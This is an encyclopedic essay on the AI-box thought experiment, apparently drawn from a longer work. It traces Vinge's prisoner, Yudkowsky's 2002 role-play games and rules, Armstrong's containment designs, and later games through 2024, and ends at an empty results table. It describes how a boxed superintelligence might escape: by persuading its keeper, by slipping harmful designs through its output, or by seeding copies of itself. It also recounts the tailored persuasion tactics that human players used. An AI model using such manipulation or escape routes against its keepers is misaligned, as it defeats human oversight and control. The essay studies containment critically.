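# The AI-box thought experiment and the use of takeover scenarios in the debate about AI alignment

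## What an AI box is and why people proposed one

An AI box is an arrangement that cuts an artificial intelligence off from the world except for a narrow channel, usually text, to its keepers. People proposed it as a precaution for when somebody builds a machine more intelligent than its makers. The keepers would study the machine inside the box and release it only once it had turned out to be safe. In *AI-Box Experiments*, a post to an internet mailing list, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2002) argued that the precaution would fail because a sufficiently intelligent AI would talk its keeper into opening the box. He had already played the AI in two text chats to make the point. Over the following two decades, the escape from the box became the opening of longer stories in which an AI takes over the world, and much of the public case that advanced AI is dangerous still relies on those stories.

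The boxed AI is a superintelligence, an AI far better than any human at almost every mental task. The usual term in texts from 2002 is "transhuman AI". Yudkowsky conceded that a box might successfully contain an AI less intelligent than a human, so the dispute is only about AIs much smarter than the people guarding them.

### The case for sealing it in

Yudkowsky's post opens with an argument he expected the list's readers to find familiar. One of two unnamed people asks why the programmers can't keep the AI in "sealed hardware", with a single communication channel to the outside, until they are convinced it is safe.

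Laboratories keep dangerous pathogens behind sealed doors without first making the pathogens harmless. A box would similarly let builders contain an AI without a theory of its goals. An AI that roams free has to have the right goals, and people disagree about what those are. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, wrote that libertarians, communists, Kantians and religious groups would each build a different "safe" free-roaming AI, but would all agree that a safe boxed one stays in the box and answers questions accurately. (An AI confined to answering questions is called an oracle AI.) Armstrong guessed that this makes the boxed version many orders of magnitude easier to get right, based on how much description the groups' values would take, though he cautioned readers against taking the calculation too literally.

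Boxing spares the builders from defining rules for the AI only while the walls alone keep it in. Once they want the AI itself to obey a rule such as "stay in the box", they have to define that rule. Armstrong thought this would be hard because the AI would need to understand its own location and the consequences of its actions in the same way its builders do.

The other attraction of a box is that refusing to release the AI seems to have no downside. The doubter in Yudkowsky's dialogue says "I can always just say no", which is plausible because a keeper who does nothing keeps the AI in. A keeper who wrongly confines a harmless AI can release it later, but releasing a dangerous one may be impossible to undo.

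Refusing to let the AI out can also do harm. If the AI offers a cure for a disease that kills thousands of people a day, thousands more die each day the keeper refuses, and a kind keeper will feel this more than a callous one. Armstrong wrote that "genuine altruism is no defence" against an AI able to offer a world without poverty, hunger or war. A keeper who wanted nothing from the AI would lose nothing by refusing, but people build a superintelligence because they want something from it. For the same reason, the builders can't just close the channel, since an AI that couldn't communicate with anyone would be almost useless to them.

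So the designs all keep some channel and try to narrow it. Armstrong's physical version is a metal cage that blocks radio signals and is perhaps filled with inert gas. It is surrounded by high explosives, with a person willing to trigger them, and buried in a concrete bunker. Other measures restrict information, and Armstrong ranked several of them, drawing on *Thinking inside the box* (2012), a longer study he wrote with Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. He ranked resetting the AI after every run, so that it cannot pursue a plan across conversations, above running it inside nested layers of simulated computers, and he ranked both above limiting what the AI learns. He had little faith in that third measure because every question a human asks gives something away, and the human cannot tell how much. *AI Boxing (Containment)*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety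 researchers, lists more exotic ideas, such as encrypting parts of the AI while it runs and giving it a virtual world in which any hostile intentions would become apparent first.

### How a box fails

A box can fail if the AI breaks through its technical barriers, persuades its keeper to let it out, or produces output that does harm when people use it. These failures need different defences, since a defence against one may do nothing to prevent the others.

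In a technical breach, the AI escapes on its own, for example through a software bug or a signal path that the designers overlooked. Preventing this is a computer security problem with an unusually able attacker. Armstrong advised "dumb" precautions over clever ones, since a superintelligence might conceivably use a blinking light to hack a very advanced lock but could not kick down a wall without limbs. He was fairly relaxed about physical containment and thought people probably already knew how to do most of it.

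An AI can get out of the box by persuading someone with the authority to release it, and stronger physical containment does not prevent this. The proposal in Yudkowsky's dialogue is more vulnerable to persuasion than it looks. The programmers are to hold the AI until they are *convinced* that it is safe, so its release depends on what they believe, and the AI's only channel out of the box is communication with them.

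Armstrong suggested limiting the AI to three possible answers, "yes", "no" and "undetermined". Each answer carries at most log₂ 3 bits, about 1.6, so a hundred of them carry less than 160 bits, roughly the content of twenty typed characters, which leaves little room for persuasion. The restriction slows persuasion but doesn't end it, because each further question gives the AI another chance to slip a message through, and even answers that look truthful can steer what people do next.

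A boxed AI could cause harm without breaking out or persuading anyone to release it, by providing a harmful design that humans then build. Armstrong wrote of brilliant technology with undetectable "poison pills". The natural defence is to check the output, and he described a method in which people ask only questions that humans could answer themselves given time. After the AI has answered, they pick a large random sample of the answers and test every one. If a thousand sampled answers all hold up, the true rate of bad answers is very probably below three in a thousand. But the method is limited to the questions for which people need the AI least, and that bound is too weak where a single bad answer could be catastrophic.

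Armstrong added a case that doesn't fit any of these neatly. An economy might come to depend so heavily on the boxed AI that nobody dares turn it off, whatever it does. The AI would then have power even though no one had released it.

The AI-box argument is the claim that a superintelligence could persuade its keepers to release it, so a box is not a sufficient safeguard. The argument covers only persuasion, not the other ways a box could fail. Yudkowsky made the same distinction in the rules for his game, under which a keeper who merely accepts a dangerous blueprint has not let the AI out. An insufficient box can still be useful, since it can deny a superintelligence a factory even if the AI can still talk. Armstrong accepted the argument but still wanted boxes, because a well-built one would leave the AI with social engineering, the manipulation of people, as its only way to escape.

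### Vinge's prisoner

The idea that a mind could escape confinement through words alone was in print nine years before Yudkowsky's post. Vernor Vinge, a San Diego State University mathematician and science fiction writer, presented it in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored that March. He predicted that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, an event he called the Singularity, after which the old models of the future would stop working. He also asked whether people could hold such an intelligence safely. The engineer Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, had proposed confining the machines, physically or by rules, then examining their results and using them. Vinge thought physical confinement "intrinsically impractical" and argued for this with a thought experiment.

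Imagine, he wrote, that you are confined to your house with limited access to outside data, and that your masters think a million times more slowly than you do. Over what feels to you like years, you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would "incidentally set you free".

If the prisoner thinks a million times faster than its masters, a year in the house lasts about half a minute outside. A master who takes ten seconds to type a reply gives the prisoner nearly four months to plan the next message. Vinge expected a mind in this position to "burn out in a few weeks of outside time", and three weeks outside would be more than 57,000 years in the house.

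Vinge's prisoner thinks faster than his captors but is otherwise an ordinary person. Vinge called this "weak superhumanity" and expected the strong form to differ profoundly, since a dog's mind running very fast for a thousand years would still not arrive at human insight. If an ordinary person with enough time could get out, a better mind certainly could. The passage also puts the reader in the prisoner's place, which avoids having to imagine what a superintelligence would say. Yudkowsky reused this device in his 2008 story "That Alien Message", where humanity as a whole is the fast-thinking captive.

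More time to think doesn't give a prisoner more facts, and "limited data access" might leave the prisoner unable to test the best plan. The reader who imagines being confined to the house also starts with a lifetime's knowledge of how people behave, which an AI would have to get from somewhere. But the masters in Vinge's story consult the prisoner because they want advice, and everything they ask tells the prisoner something about them. The passage makes escape plausible when captors listen to the prisoner and act on what they hear. It doesn't show much about captors who don't, though they would also gain little from keeping the prisoner.

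The prisoner in Vinge's version also escapes differently than in Yudkowsky's more famous one. Vinge's masters follow advice that seems useful and free the prisoner as a side effect, without ever having to decide to, so the case is closer to harmful output than to persuasion. Yudkowsky makes the bolder claim that the keeper knows exactly what is at issue and opens the door anyway.

Vinge's second objection was to the other half of Drexler's proposal, the rules. He argued that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would also make it clearly less able than a machine without them, so competition among humans would favour the more dangerous machines. The same reasoning applies equally to restricting a machine to a narrow text channel.

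### The mailing lists

The people who took this up met on email lists. One was the Extropians list, a forum for transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome the limits of human life. In September 1998 its members spent two weeks debating Vinge's singularity. The economist Robin Hanson published a selection of the posts, *15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998), including one by the programmer Hal Finney on whether humans could understand posthumans any better than insects understand humans. Yudkowsky, born in September 1979, was a member in his teens. In *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999), a message about a rival list he had started, he described the Extropians list at its height as extremely intelligent people "throwing off sparkles of concentrated future shock", but he also reported complaints that it had too little practical discussion and too many poor posts.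 Another list, SL4, short for "Shock Level Four", followed in February 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. It was meant for people who already knew the basics. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST* (2002), Yudkowsky thanked the Extropy Institute for lending its chat server, so the two circles evidently overlapped. In July 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013.

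The institute's stated mission in those years was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", where "Friendly" meant that its goals would be good for people. If a box were enough, the difficult work of giving an AI good goals could wait until after somebody had built one. Yudkowsky had built his career on the view that this work could not wait. That doesn't make him wrong about boxes, but he was not neutral. Many of the people he was arguing with were friends who shared his enthusiasm for AI.

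### Argument, game and scenario

The phrase "AI box" came to mean an argument, a game and a kind of story, and critics and defenders often switch between these meanings.

The argument runs roughly as follows. The keeper can open the box and will do so if they come to want to. What people want depends partly on what others say to them. A superintelligence would be better than any human at finding the right thing to say, so with enough conversation it would find it. This last step is doubtful because it assumes that there is something that would persuade a determined keeper. The doubter in Yudkowsky's dialogue cannot imagine any such words, but that is weak evidence, since a superintelligence would be much better at finding them. The believer cannot produce the words either, so neither can settle the disagreement.

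Yudkowsky devised the AI-Box Experiment to move a stalled debate forward. One person plays the boxed AI, another plays the gatekeeper with sole power to release it, and they talk. Both players are human and know that no real AI will go free, so the game doesn't directly test whether a superintelligence could talk its way out. A win for the AI player shows that one person talked another into a release under those conditions, while a loss shows very little, because a superintelligence might succeed where a clever human fails. Yudkowsky described the results as "strictly anecdotal evidence". Armstrong drew a stronger conclusion, citing Yudkowsky's wins as proof that even humans can argue their way out and adding that a real oracle AI "should be much more skilled". The claim about skill is hard to dispute, but the inference from the games depends on the gatekeepers having resisted as stubbornly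 as someone guarding a real superintelligence would. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and conclude that boxes work because the game is unconvincing.

A takeover scenario is a step-by-step story in which an AI gains control of the world against human wishes. Escape from a box may be the first step, but the AI must then acquire money or machinery, avoid discovery and overcome any resistance. Every step must happen, so the scenario is no more likely than its least likely step. If each of five steps has an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has a chance of about 33 percent. The chance of takeover in general can be higher, since other scenarios can lead to the same outcome. The AI-box argument covers only the escape, and some scenarios don't include that step. An AI might persuade its gatekeeper to release it, as the argument predicts, but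 be caught before it could take over. Or its builders might connect it to the internet on the first day, so that it has no gatekeeper to persuade.

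## 2002: the two games on the mailing lists

The dispute over whether an AI could talk its way out of confinement was more than three years old when Yudkowsky first bet on it. In December 1998 Brian Atkins, who would later co-found the Singularity Institute with him, asked the Extropians list about containing a superintelligent AI. Many members seemed to believe that it would break out no matter what its keepers did, which Atkins found "a little far-fetched". In *Re: Singularity: AI Morality (AI containment)*, Atkins (1998) imagined a corporation that builds a "slave" AI to take down its rivals and keeps it in a secure room, cut off from the internet, with very strict procedures for the people who deal with it. He thought this ought to work unless something silly happened, as on television.

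Dan Fabulich (1998) wrote in the same thread that the AI wouldn't need to defeat the security. It would work out that it was in a box and that humans could open it, and then it would only have to "convince a few of US". Another member, Billy Brown, listed several escape routes. The AI might persuade or bribe a keeper, give away valuable software with seeds of itself inside, go to court as a slave held against its will, or get reporters to take up its cause. Brown thought of these in fifteen minutes and wondered what something much smarter would come up with.

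Yudkowsky (1998) gave a reason to expect persuasion to work. Human brains devote a great deal of machinery to persuasion, and their defences evolved against attacks by other humans, which leaves gaps for other kinds of attacker. He thought it quite likely that a superintelligence that fully understood this machinery could find those gaps. It would need to persuade only one human to make the first opening.

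A year later Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: purpose of AIs*, imagined himself guarding an AI with sixteen times a human's processing power that was four times as smart as he was. It ran on an isolated computer that could only print text, and he started out "absolutely determined not to let it out". He thought he knew enough cognitive science to notice anything peculiar happening to his mind and smash the machine with a sledgehammer in time. To win, the AI would have to wear down his determination so gradually that he didn't notice until it was gone. He thought that "might be a fair fight", but he expected to lose eventually if he kept talking and never used the sledgehammer, and he gave himself no chance against a much stronger intelligence.

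In the same message, Yudkowsky wrote that in real life he would let the AI out immediately "because I'm its friend", and that this would be the correct thing to do. Later accounts of the AI-box argument tend to leave this remark out. In 2002 he still expected the keeper to open the box, but by then he was using that prediction to warn against relying on boxes.

### Two bets

Yudkowsky (2008) recalled in *Shut up and do the impossible!* how the first game came about. Somebody had once again proposed keeping the AI isolated in a computer, and he had once again replied that it would persuade its keeper to release it. The other person found it hard to imagine "ANY possible combination of words" that could make him go against something he had firmly resolved to believe. This time Yudkowsky offered to play "a brain in a box" and to pay $10 if the doubter kept him in for the whole session. The doubter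 could resolve beforehand to believe anything, as strongly as he liked, and neither of them would ever reveal what went on. They played in March 2002, and the gatekeeper, Nathan Russell, let the AI out.

David McFadzean, a better-known figure in the community, had heard about Russell's game but said that one release "doesn't constitute a proof". He was still convinced that nothing Yudkowsky could say would get him to open the box. Yudkowsky asked whether he believed that even a transhuman AI couldn't persuade him. After some serious thought, McFadzean said he couldn't imagine anything such an AI could say that would work. They agreed on a $20 stake and played in July, and McFadzean let the AI out too.

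McFadzean was right that Russell's decision to let the AI out proved nothing about anyone else, and a more stubborn gatekeeper might well have kept it in. But McFadzean's evidence that he was more stubborn was that he felt certain, and Russell had felt certain too.

His game also ran to about four hours, although he had agreed to only two. He could have stopped after two hours and collected his $20, so whatever Yudkowsky typed in that time must have made it seem worth continuing. A real keeper, who wants something from the AI, would have stronger reasons to stay at the terminal.

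### The rules, written afterwards

Yudkowsky announced both results to the Extropians list on 6 July 2002, with a link to a page of suggested rules he had written after the McFadzean game. The two gatekeepers, Russell and McFadzean, had agreed in advance only to secrecy and the two-hour minimum, so the page is a guide only to later games. Yudkowsky wrote there that he had voluntarily followed the restrictions on the AI player in both games, and that he wished he had thought to specify the restrictions on the gatekeeper earlier.

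The rules forbid real bribes and threats. Inside the fiction, the AI player may promise the gatekeeper anything, including "the moon and the stars on a diamond chain". But the human playing the AI may not offer the human playing the gatekeeper $100 after the session, get somebody else to offer it, or hire thugs. The only real money involved is the handicap, Yudkowsky's term for the sum the AI player pays if the gatekeeper refuses to release the AI. The gatekeeper therefore earns a little by refusing and pays nothing for releasing the AI.

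The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper "really, voluntarily" decides to let the AI go. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing "You are out" in answer to some other question doesn't count. Neither does persuading the gatekeeper to accept a blueprint for a nanotechnology factory, or to allow an internet connection that supposedly only brings information in. A real AI could use the factory to escape, or the connection, since even a request for a web page sends out some text. In this respect the AI player has a harder job than a real AI would.

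The gatekeeper must talk to the AI for an agreed minimum time and may not turn away and listen to classical music. Until that time is up, the gatekeeper also may not threaten to destroy the hardware as soon as the AI argues for its freedom. This rules out the sledgehammer, Yudkowsky's own best defence in 1999. A laboratory could adopt that defence, but the game doesn't test how well it would work.

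One rule stops the gatekeeper from stalling for the whole session with impossible demands. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say that here is one, and the game treats the cure as real. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can announce that a week has passed and carry on. But the gatekeeper then goes without the sleep, second thoughts and other people's opinions that a real week would bring.

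The gatekeeper may resist with logic, with bad logic, by refusing to be convinced, or by dropping out of character, and can therefore lose every argument and still win the game. This rule is why the two releases puzzle outsiders so much. In 2008 Yudkowsky quoted a forum commenter who would have typed "No" every few minutes while reading other web pages. The protocol requires the gatekeeper to stay engaged, so reading other pages isn't allowed, but an attentive gatekeeper may type "No" as often as they like.

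In Yudkowsky's experiment, one person has both the power and the recognised right to release the AI. A real AI might escape through "a night janitor with a cellphone", but Yudkowsky wanted to know whether it could persuade somebody entitled to decide. The gatekeeper may invent advice from friends and make the AI answer it, but may not consult real friends or require the AI to address a simulated committee. An organisation guarding a real superintelligence could easily require several people to approve its release. Yudkowsky suggested committee variants, including one in which the AI can speak secretly to each member, but said he didn't have time to run them.

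The AI player supplies all test results. The gatekeeper can't announce that the cancer cure killed the patients, or that the programmers deliberately built a hostile AI, unless the AI player chooses that version of events. If the gatekeeper inspects the AI's source code, the AI player decides what the inspection finds. Yudkowsky's reason was that a sufficiently advanced AI could rewrite its own code and disguise its thoughts. That may be true, but the rule makes it an assumption of the game. A gatekeeper with a reliable way to catch the AI lying would be in a very different position, which the game cannot represent.

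The gatekeeper is free to ignore all such findings. Yudkowsky gave the example of a gatekeeper who says, in effect, that how the AI was built doesn't matter because it isn't getting out.

Within these limits, the AI player may use any means of persuasion, including lying. Even a phone call outside the game to say that the AI is being honest may be a tactic, so an AI player who needs the gatekeeper's trust in a real emergency has to concede the game. The AI player may also argue about the rules, but the gatekeeper decides any dispute over them.

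Yudkowsky also suggested that the players publicly announce the game and the stake in advance, and that the loser report the result. A gatekeeper who releases the AI sends a message admitting it, with a digital signature if possible, and an AI player who fails to get out also sends a message. This protects outsiders against a player who invents a victory.

Some of this is lopsided by the ordinary standards of a game, but Yudkowsky didn't mind because he was trying to answer a question. Anders Sandberg, later one of Armstrong's co-authors on boxing, proposed turning the game into a role-playing scenario (Sandberg 2002, *Re: AI-Box Experiments*). He wanted a story that would give the gatekeeper a stronger motive to resist, and a committee or an audience in place of one person. He was tempted to try it with his own gaming group but feared it would be too easy, since in their last session they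 had accepted a proposal from a posthuman with a bad reputation. Yudkowsky (2002) replied that he would like to hear the results, provided Sandberg labelled them as role-playing. A role-playing game should give both sides a fair chance of winning, whereas if the AI's side had turned out to have no chance in his experiment, "that would have been a fair answer to the question".

### What a release would prove

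The protocol sets out each side's position, which Yudkowsky described as a "very strong claim under dispute". The believer thinks "a transhuman can take over a human mind through a text-only terminal". The doubter says "I can't imagine how even a real transhuman AI could persuade me" to open the box "once I've made up my mind".

Both statements could be true, because the believer is making a claim about superintelligences and the doubter is reporting what he can imagine. To defend the box, the doubter must also claim that because he can't imagine words that would persuade him, none exist. The game tests that inference. If Russell couldn't think of anything that would persuade him, and a few hours later something did, his failure to think of it was poor evidence that he was safe. Yudkowsky later compared the doubter's brain to a computer "running a search that hasn't yet turned up a path".

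Michael Wiik, another member of the Extropians list, called the whole idea ridiculous and asked what such games would prove. He objected that the AI player might lie, and that the first lie might be agreeing to the protocol. Yudkowsky (2002) answered that the AI player couldn't cheat without the gatekeeper's consent, because the gatekeeper rules on violations and has to send the message admitting the release. He added, "If you can get consent, that shows something in itself." He said that people kept telling him they couldn't imagine anything even a transhuman AI could say that would convince them, and that the experiment was meant "to show that they are wrong".

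That is a reasonable answer to Wiik's worry about a dishonest AI player, but it does less to address a gatekeeper who gives in too easily. A release also supports a much smaller claim than the believer's, because it is one decision about an imaginary machine and the rules require it to be voluntary. Yudkowsky needs an argument *a fortiori*, that what is possible in a harder case must be possible in an easier one, to get from there to a superintelligence taking over a mind. Hal Finney (2002), the programmer who had taken part in the 1998 singularity debate, made this step explicitly. He wrote that he would never have believed two hours of talk could change the mind of someone with a firm commitment, and that "a super-intelligence should be far more able to convince people".

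If a human gets a gatekeeper to open the box by typing certain words, a superintelligence in the same position, facing the same gatekeeper, could type those words or choose better ones. So it would do at least as well as the human. This argument is sound as long as only the persuader's ability changes, but other things also change between the game and a real box.

The stakes in the game are much lower than they would be in a real case. When Russell and McFadzean opened the box, they lost ten or twenty dollars and had to send a slightly embarrassing message to a mailing list. Somebody guarding a real superintelligence might believe that a mistake would kill a great many people, and the words that worked on Russell might not work on that person. But the temptations in the game are imaginary too, whereas a real keeper who was offered a cancer cure would be thinking of real patients. The game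 therefore weakens the reasons for releasing the AI as well as the reasons for holding it, and it's hard to say which it weakens more, so a real AI wouldn't clearly find it easier to get out.

Finney mainly doubted how committed the gatekeepers had been. They said they were firm, but he wanted to know why they wanted to keep the AI in and what they imagined would happen if they changed their minds. A gatekeeper who can't answer these questions has little reason to keep refusing once the AI starts arguing for its release. Finney proposed that outsiders question the gatekeeper in public before the game and suggest reasons to refuse, so that readers could see how strong the commitment was.

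Yudkowsky (2002) corrected him on the time, noting that McFadzean had held out for about four hours, and called the proposal "a very interesting point". He promised to suggest it the next time he set up a game, and he added it to the protocol page as a reader's recommendation. For the two games he had already played, the public had only each gatekeeper's word that he had been determined.

Colin Hales (2002) doubted that a sealed AI could ever learn enough about people to argue with them. He compared it to learning the piano by correspondence, with no keyboard, ears or fingers, and without ever having heard a piano. A mind might conceivably work out the subtleties of human behaviour by abstract reasoning alone, but he thought it would have to live in the world to understand it. In that case, an AI with enough insight into its jailer to win the argument could not have begun in a box. If its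 builders had copied it into the box from outside, the original would already be free.

This points to a weakness in the *a fortiori* step. Like Vinge's prisoner, Yudkowsky had a lifetime's knowledge of people. He also knew the mailing lists, their members' hopes for AI, and how such people argue. A superintelligence developed in isolation might reason far better but know too little about its keeper to make use of that ability, in which case Yudkowsky had the easier job.

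Yudkowsky (2002) mostly agreed with Hales. He expected people to keep proposing a larger box, such as a sealed laboratory, or an AI that is trained in contact with the outside world and boxed afterwards. He wrote that these proposals would be moot if someone could clearly demonstrate that humans can't keep the AI in. His answer is a little circular, because Hales had given a reason to doubt that a game between two humans could show that. The idea of training first and boxing later turned out to matter more than Hales's isolated machine, because companies now train language models on enormous amounts of human writing before anyone decides how to confine them.

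The person playing the AI may also have arguments that a real boxed AI would not. He could suggest that a reported release would make people take the dangers of AI more seriously. A gatekeeper might think that worth $20, but nobody would free a dangerous AI to publicise the danger. Read strictly, the protocol's ban on "any real-world considerations" would exclude this argument. But Yudkowsky's examples of such considerations are all bribes and threats, and a gatekeeper who found the argument persuasive would also be the one deciding whether it was allowed.

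Yudkowsky's policy at the time was to play only against people who advocated boxing a transhuman AI and said they couldn't imagine how it would persuade them. They were the right opponents for a bet about overconfidence, but they may also have been unusually easy to draw into an argument. In 1999 Yudkowsky had written that an AI "could simply waltz out" past anyone willing to talk philosophy with it, and people who debated the Singularity by email were very willing to do that. Under the protocol's default rules, the gatekeeper also played someone who knew the AI project intimately. An incurious guard with strict orders might be much harder to persuade, although it's doubtful that anyone would let such a guard decide when a superintelligence is safe.

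The inference from a human player to an AI therefore holds for skill but is shaky on almost everything else. The releases are still evidence against the doubters' plan, which depends on keepers who can trust themselves not to be wrongly convinced. Two people who had expressed such trust in themselves were mistaken about what a human could talk them into, at least in a game.

### The missing transcripts

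When a list member called Zero Powers asked to see the conversations, Yudkowsky (2002) refused. He wrote that secrecy was "part of the point", because otherwise everyone would read the transcript and say that it wouldn't have convinced *them*. He expected advocates of boxing to find it harder to convince themselves that it couldn't happen to them if they didn't know what had happened to the gatekeeper.

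This argument for secrecy has some merit. Whether a four-hour conversation persuades someone may depend on who he is and what he said in the first hour. Someone reading it later, at leisure and looking for flaws, would learn little about how a conversation designed for him might affect him. But secrecy also keeps readers from checking whether the gatekeeper resisted in earnest, as Finney had asked, and people arguing about the games have raised that problem ever since. Finney's public questioning would have supplied some of the missing evidence without revealing what was said in the game.

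Secrecy in the protocol is also meant to spare both players real-world embarrassment over the AI player's trickery or the gatekeeper's obstinacy. An AI player who expected an audience might hold back from being cruel or manipulative, and a gatekeeper might feel ashamed to answer a good argument with a flat refusal. Publication is still allowed if both players agree.

Yudkowsky gave Zero Powers one more reason, which reads like a joke. He didn't want anyone else "to know the human root password". A root password gives complete control over a computer, so the remark suggests that a single phrase or trick would work on anybody. But in 2008, after playing three more games, he said that there was "no super-clever special trick", that he hadn't bribed the other player, and that he "just did it the hard way". If that is right, the transcripts would show hours of work on one particular person, and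 there would be no reason to expect the same words to work on someone else.

In the protocol, Yudkowsky advised people who kept asking to "respect the unknown unknowns". He claimed less for the results than many people who have since cited them. He wrote that although he sometimes called the game an "experiment" or a "simulation", its results were "strictly anecdotal evidence", and that whether this was better than no evidence was "between you and your philosophy of science".

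## 2002 to 2024: later games and what the record supports

By 2008 Yudkowsky had played three more games as the AI, against people who offered him thousands of dollars if he could talk them into opening the box. In 2002 he had instead stood to pay the gatekeeper for refusing. After checking that his new opponents could afford to lose, he won the first game and lost the next two, which made three wins in five overall. In his 2008 essay he admitted that these gatekeepers were not the doubters he had designed the game for. They didn't seem to believe that they could resist a real superintelligence and were "just curious". He stopped playing because he "didn't like the person I turned into when I started to lose".

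Carl Shulman, an AI risk researcher, was the gatekeeper who let Yudkowsky out. In later online discussions, Shulman said that he had gone in "with an intention of being indifferent to the stakes" because he wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods. He thought Yudkowsky had grown overconfident after beating him and couldn't beat anyone with a real outside incentive to win, whether money or status. Shulman also wrote, "I remain an advocate of AI boxing (where it makes sense)". If Yudkowsky had used an argument against boxing that convinces everyone who hears it, Shulman would presumably have opposed boxing after the game.

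Russell Wallace was one of the two gatekeepers who kept him in. Wallace treated the question of releasing the AI as a serious one throughout, but "at no point was I on the verge of doing it", as he is quoted in *AI-box experiment*, an entry on the sceptics' website RationalWiki. Wallace's account is a small piece of evidence against the common assumption that a gatekeeper is safe only while refusing to take the AI seriously.

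The longest series of games is also the worst documented. Justin Corwin played the AI 26 times, according to the wiki entry on boxing at LessWrong, a web forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's writing. He set no time limit and approached his gatekeepers himself, whereas Yudkowsky's had come to him. The entry gives no count of releases, only the statement that both men got out many times but not every time. In 2013 a LessWrong reader, commenting on Tuxedage's report of later games, *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, tried to recall what seems to be the same series, but warned of an "extremely fallible" memory. As the reader remembered it, the gatekeepers had probably all come from outside the community. Everyone opened the box except a fundamentalist Christian who thought AI research immoral and refused to discuss the matter past a certain point. The reader also recalled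 that hostile AIs got out faster on average than friendly ones.

If that is accurate, Corwin's games would answer the complaint that only enthusiasts give in. But his gatekeepers released the hostile AIs sooner, which would make it hard to believe they were picturing a real danger. The account comes from a half-remembered post about unidentified people, so it can't settle much either way.

### Tuxedage's games

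Tuxedage, a LessWrong member, wrote far more about playing than Yudkowsky did. In January 2013, Tuxedage played the AI for the first time and lost to a gatekeeper called MixedNuts, who held out for about six hours. In September, Tuxedage played the gatekeeper under Yudkowsky's rules against Fjoelsvider, who thought escape would be easy. After 80 minutes, Tuxedage persuaded Fjoelsvider to give up and stay in the box. A good argument for staying presumably wouldn't make a real AI give up if it wanted to get out.

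Tuxedage then played the AI against SoundLogic, who had won every earlier game as gatekeeper and paid $20 to play, with $40 more due if he gave in. SoundLogic gave in after about two hours and 12,000 words. Tuxedage had spent hours beforehand learning how SoundLogic reasoned and what he valued, and had scripted 30 to 40 approaches, knowing he would have time for seven or eight at most. They ranged from logical argument to emotional pressure, and he had tailored most of them to SoundLogic. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's remark that he had no trick and did it "the hard way".

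Tuxedage had also changed the rules to require the gatekeeper to answer what the AI player wrote and do nothing else during the game. Tuxedage thought this kept to the spirit of the experiment, since a gatekeeper who types "k" after every message barely tests the AI player's arguments, but admitted that the requirement to reply had helped the AI player. The plan relied on quick arguments that left SoundLogic little time to think, whereas a real gatekeeper could take longer to reply.

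When a reader asked SoundLogic whether he still stood by his decision, he answered, "After a fair bit of thought, I don't." He described it as something like a phase that Tuxedage had put him into. Such second thoughts come too late if the box opens as soon as one person types the words, but a waiting period might leave time for them. The game can't test a waiting period, because the AI player can announce that a week has gone by.

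The win brought many challengers, and Tuxedage accepted the two highest bidders. Both paid $300 to play and would have owed another $750 for a release. One of them, Alexei, had called the earlier releases "weak sauce". While preparing, he realised that he might have to open the box if the AI player could invent a world in which opening it was obviously right. He therefore asked that the gatekeeper decide the facts of the scenario, a change Tuxedage describes in *AI Box Experiment Update #3*. If the AI player claimed that 150,000 people died for every day of refusal, Alexei could reply that in this world nobody dies. He held out for two and a half hours, came close to losing a couple of times, and was convinced afterwards that he would have lost under the original rule.

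That is only one man's guess about a game he didn't play, but it suggests that AI players owe some of their success to being able to make up the evidence. In a laboratory neither side could do that, and somebody would have to find out what was true.

The other challenger, an anonymous gatekeeper, had studied Tuxedage's accounts of earlier games and prepared deceptive tactics to disrupt a player who relied on a script. The two talked for five hours. The gatekeeper recognised Tuxedage's main line of attack just before it would have worked, and thought there was a large chance they would have given in if they hadn't read those accounts.

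Tuxedage counted three wins and three losses in the series, but that tally includes success as a gatekeeper. Tuxedage described playing the AI in four games and being released in one. "I'm not sure what this proves", Tuxedage wrote, adding that these gatekeepers, unlike Yudkowsky's first two, had accepted beforehand that they could lose to a real AI.

### A published release, a bureaucrat and a housemate

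*How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (pinkgothic, 2015) includes the log of a game in which pinkgothic played the AI, published with the gatekeeper's consent. The gatekeeper, Tarwedge, had put his chance of losing at zero. He kept pinkgothic busy with questions for most of the session, but an appeal to his compassion for a confined mind eventually moved him to release the AI. Under the agreed terms, pinkgothic had already lost two minutes earlier, when the two and a half hours ran out, but Tarwedge hadn't looked at the clock.

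Tarwedge's computer restarted in the middle of the game, leaving a gap in the log that the players filled from memory. Alexandra Surdina, a LessWrong member who reviewed the session, counted it as a win but thought a stipulation pinkgothic made before the game might have nudged Tarwedge towards believing that the AI was built well. The stipulation was that competent people had built the AI and trusted the gatekeeper to judge it.

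A larger difficulty is that the players had been role-playing partners for several years. Tarwedge threw himself into the part of the project's head, and pinkgothic thought this made it hard for him to step out of character and refuse. Somebody immersed in a story may open the box because the character would, which doesn't show that the person would do the same. A real keeper, however, couldn't step out of the situation at all.

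Another AI player faced a gatekeeper who kept stalling with bureaucratic excuses. *I played as AI in AI Box, and it was generally frustrating* describes 2 hours and 20 minutes of hearing that somebody had outlawed a test, or that the gatekeeper would have to check with a colleague. The gatekeeper never let the AI out, but the AI did obtain the medical databases of 500 American hospitals, round-the-clock video from people's phones, and permission to release nanobots into the atmosphere. Under Yudkowsky's rules, the AI lost, but a gatekeeper's win does not always mean that containment worked. The player noted that in real life this outcome would be much the same as escaping, while a commenter objected that human engineers had checked the nanobots and that sneaking something past them might be hard.

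The most recent game is from 2024. Datawitch, a software engineer, describes it in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*. Ra, a housemate, proposed the game, but Datawitch, who thought losing was impossible, at first saw no point in playing. The two typed to each other from separate rooms for about four hours, with no money at stake, until Datawitch opened the box.

| Date | AI player and gatekeeper | Stakes | Rules and length | Outcome |
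|---|---|---|---|---|
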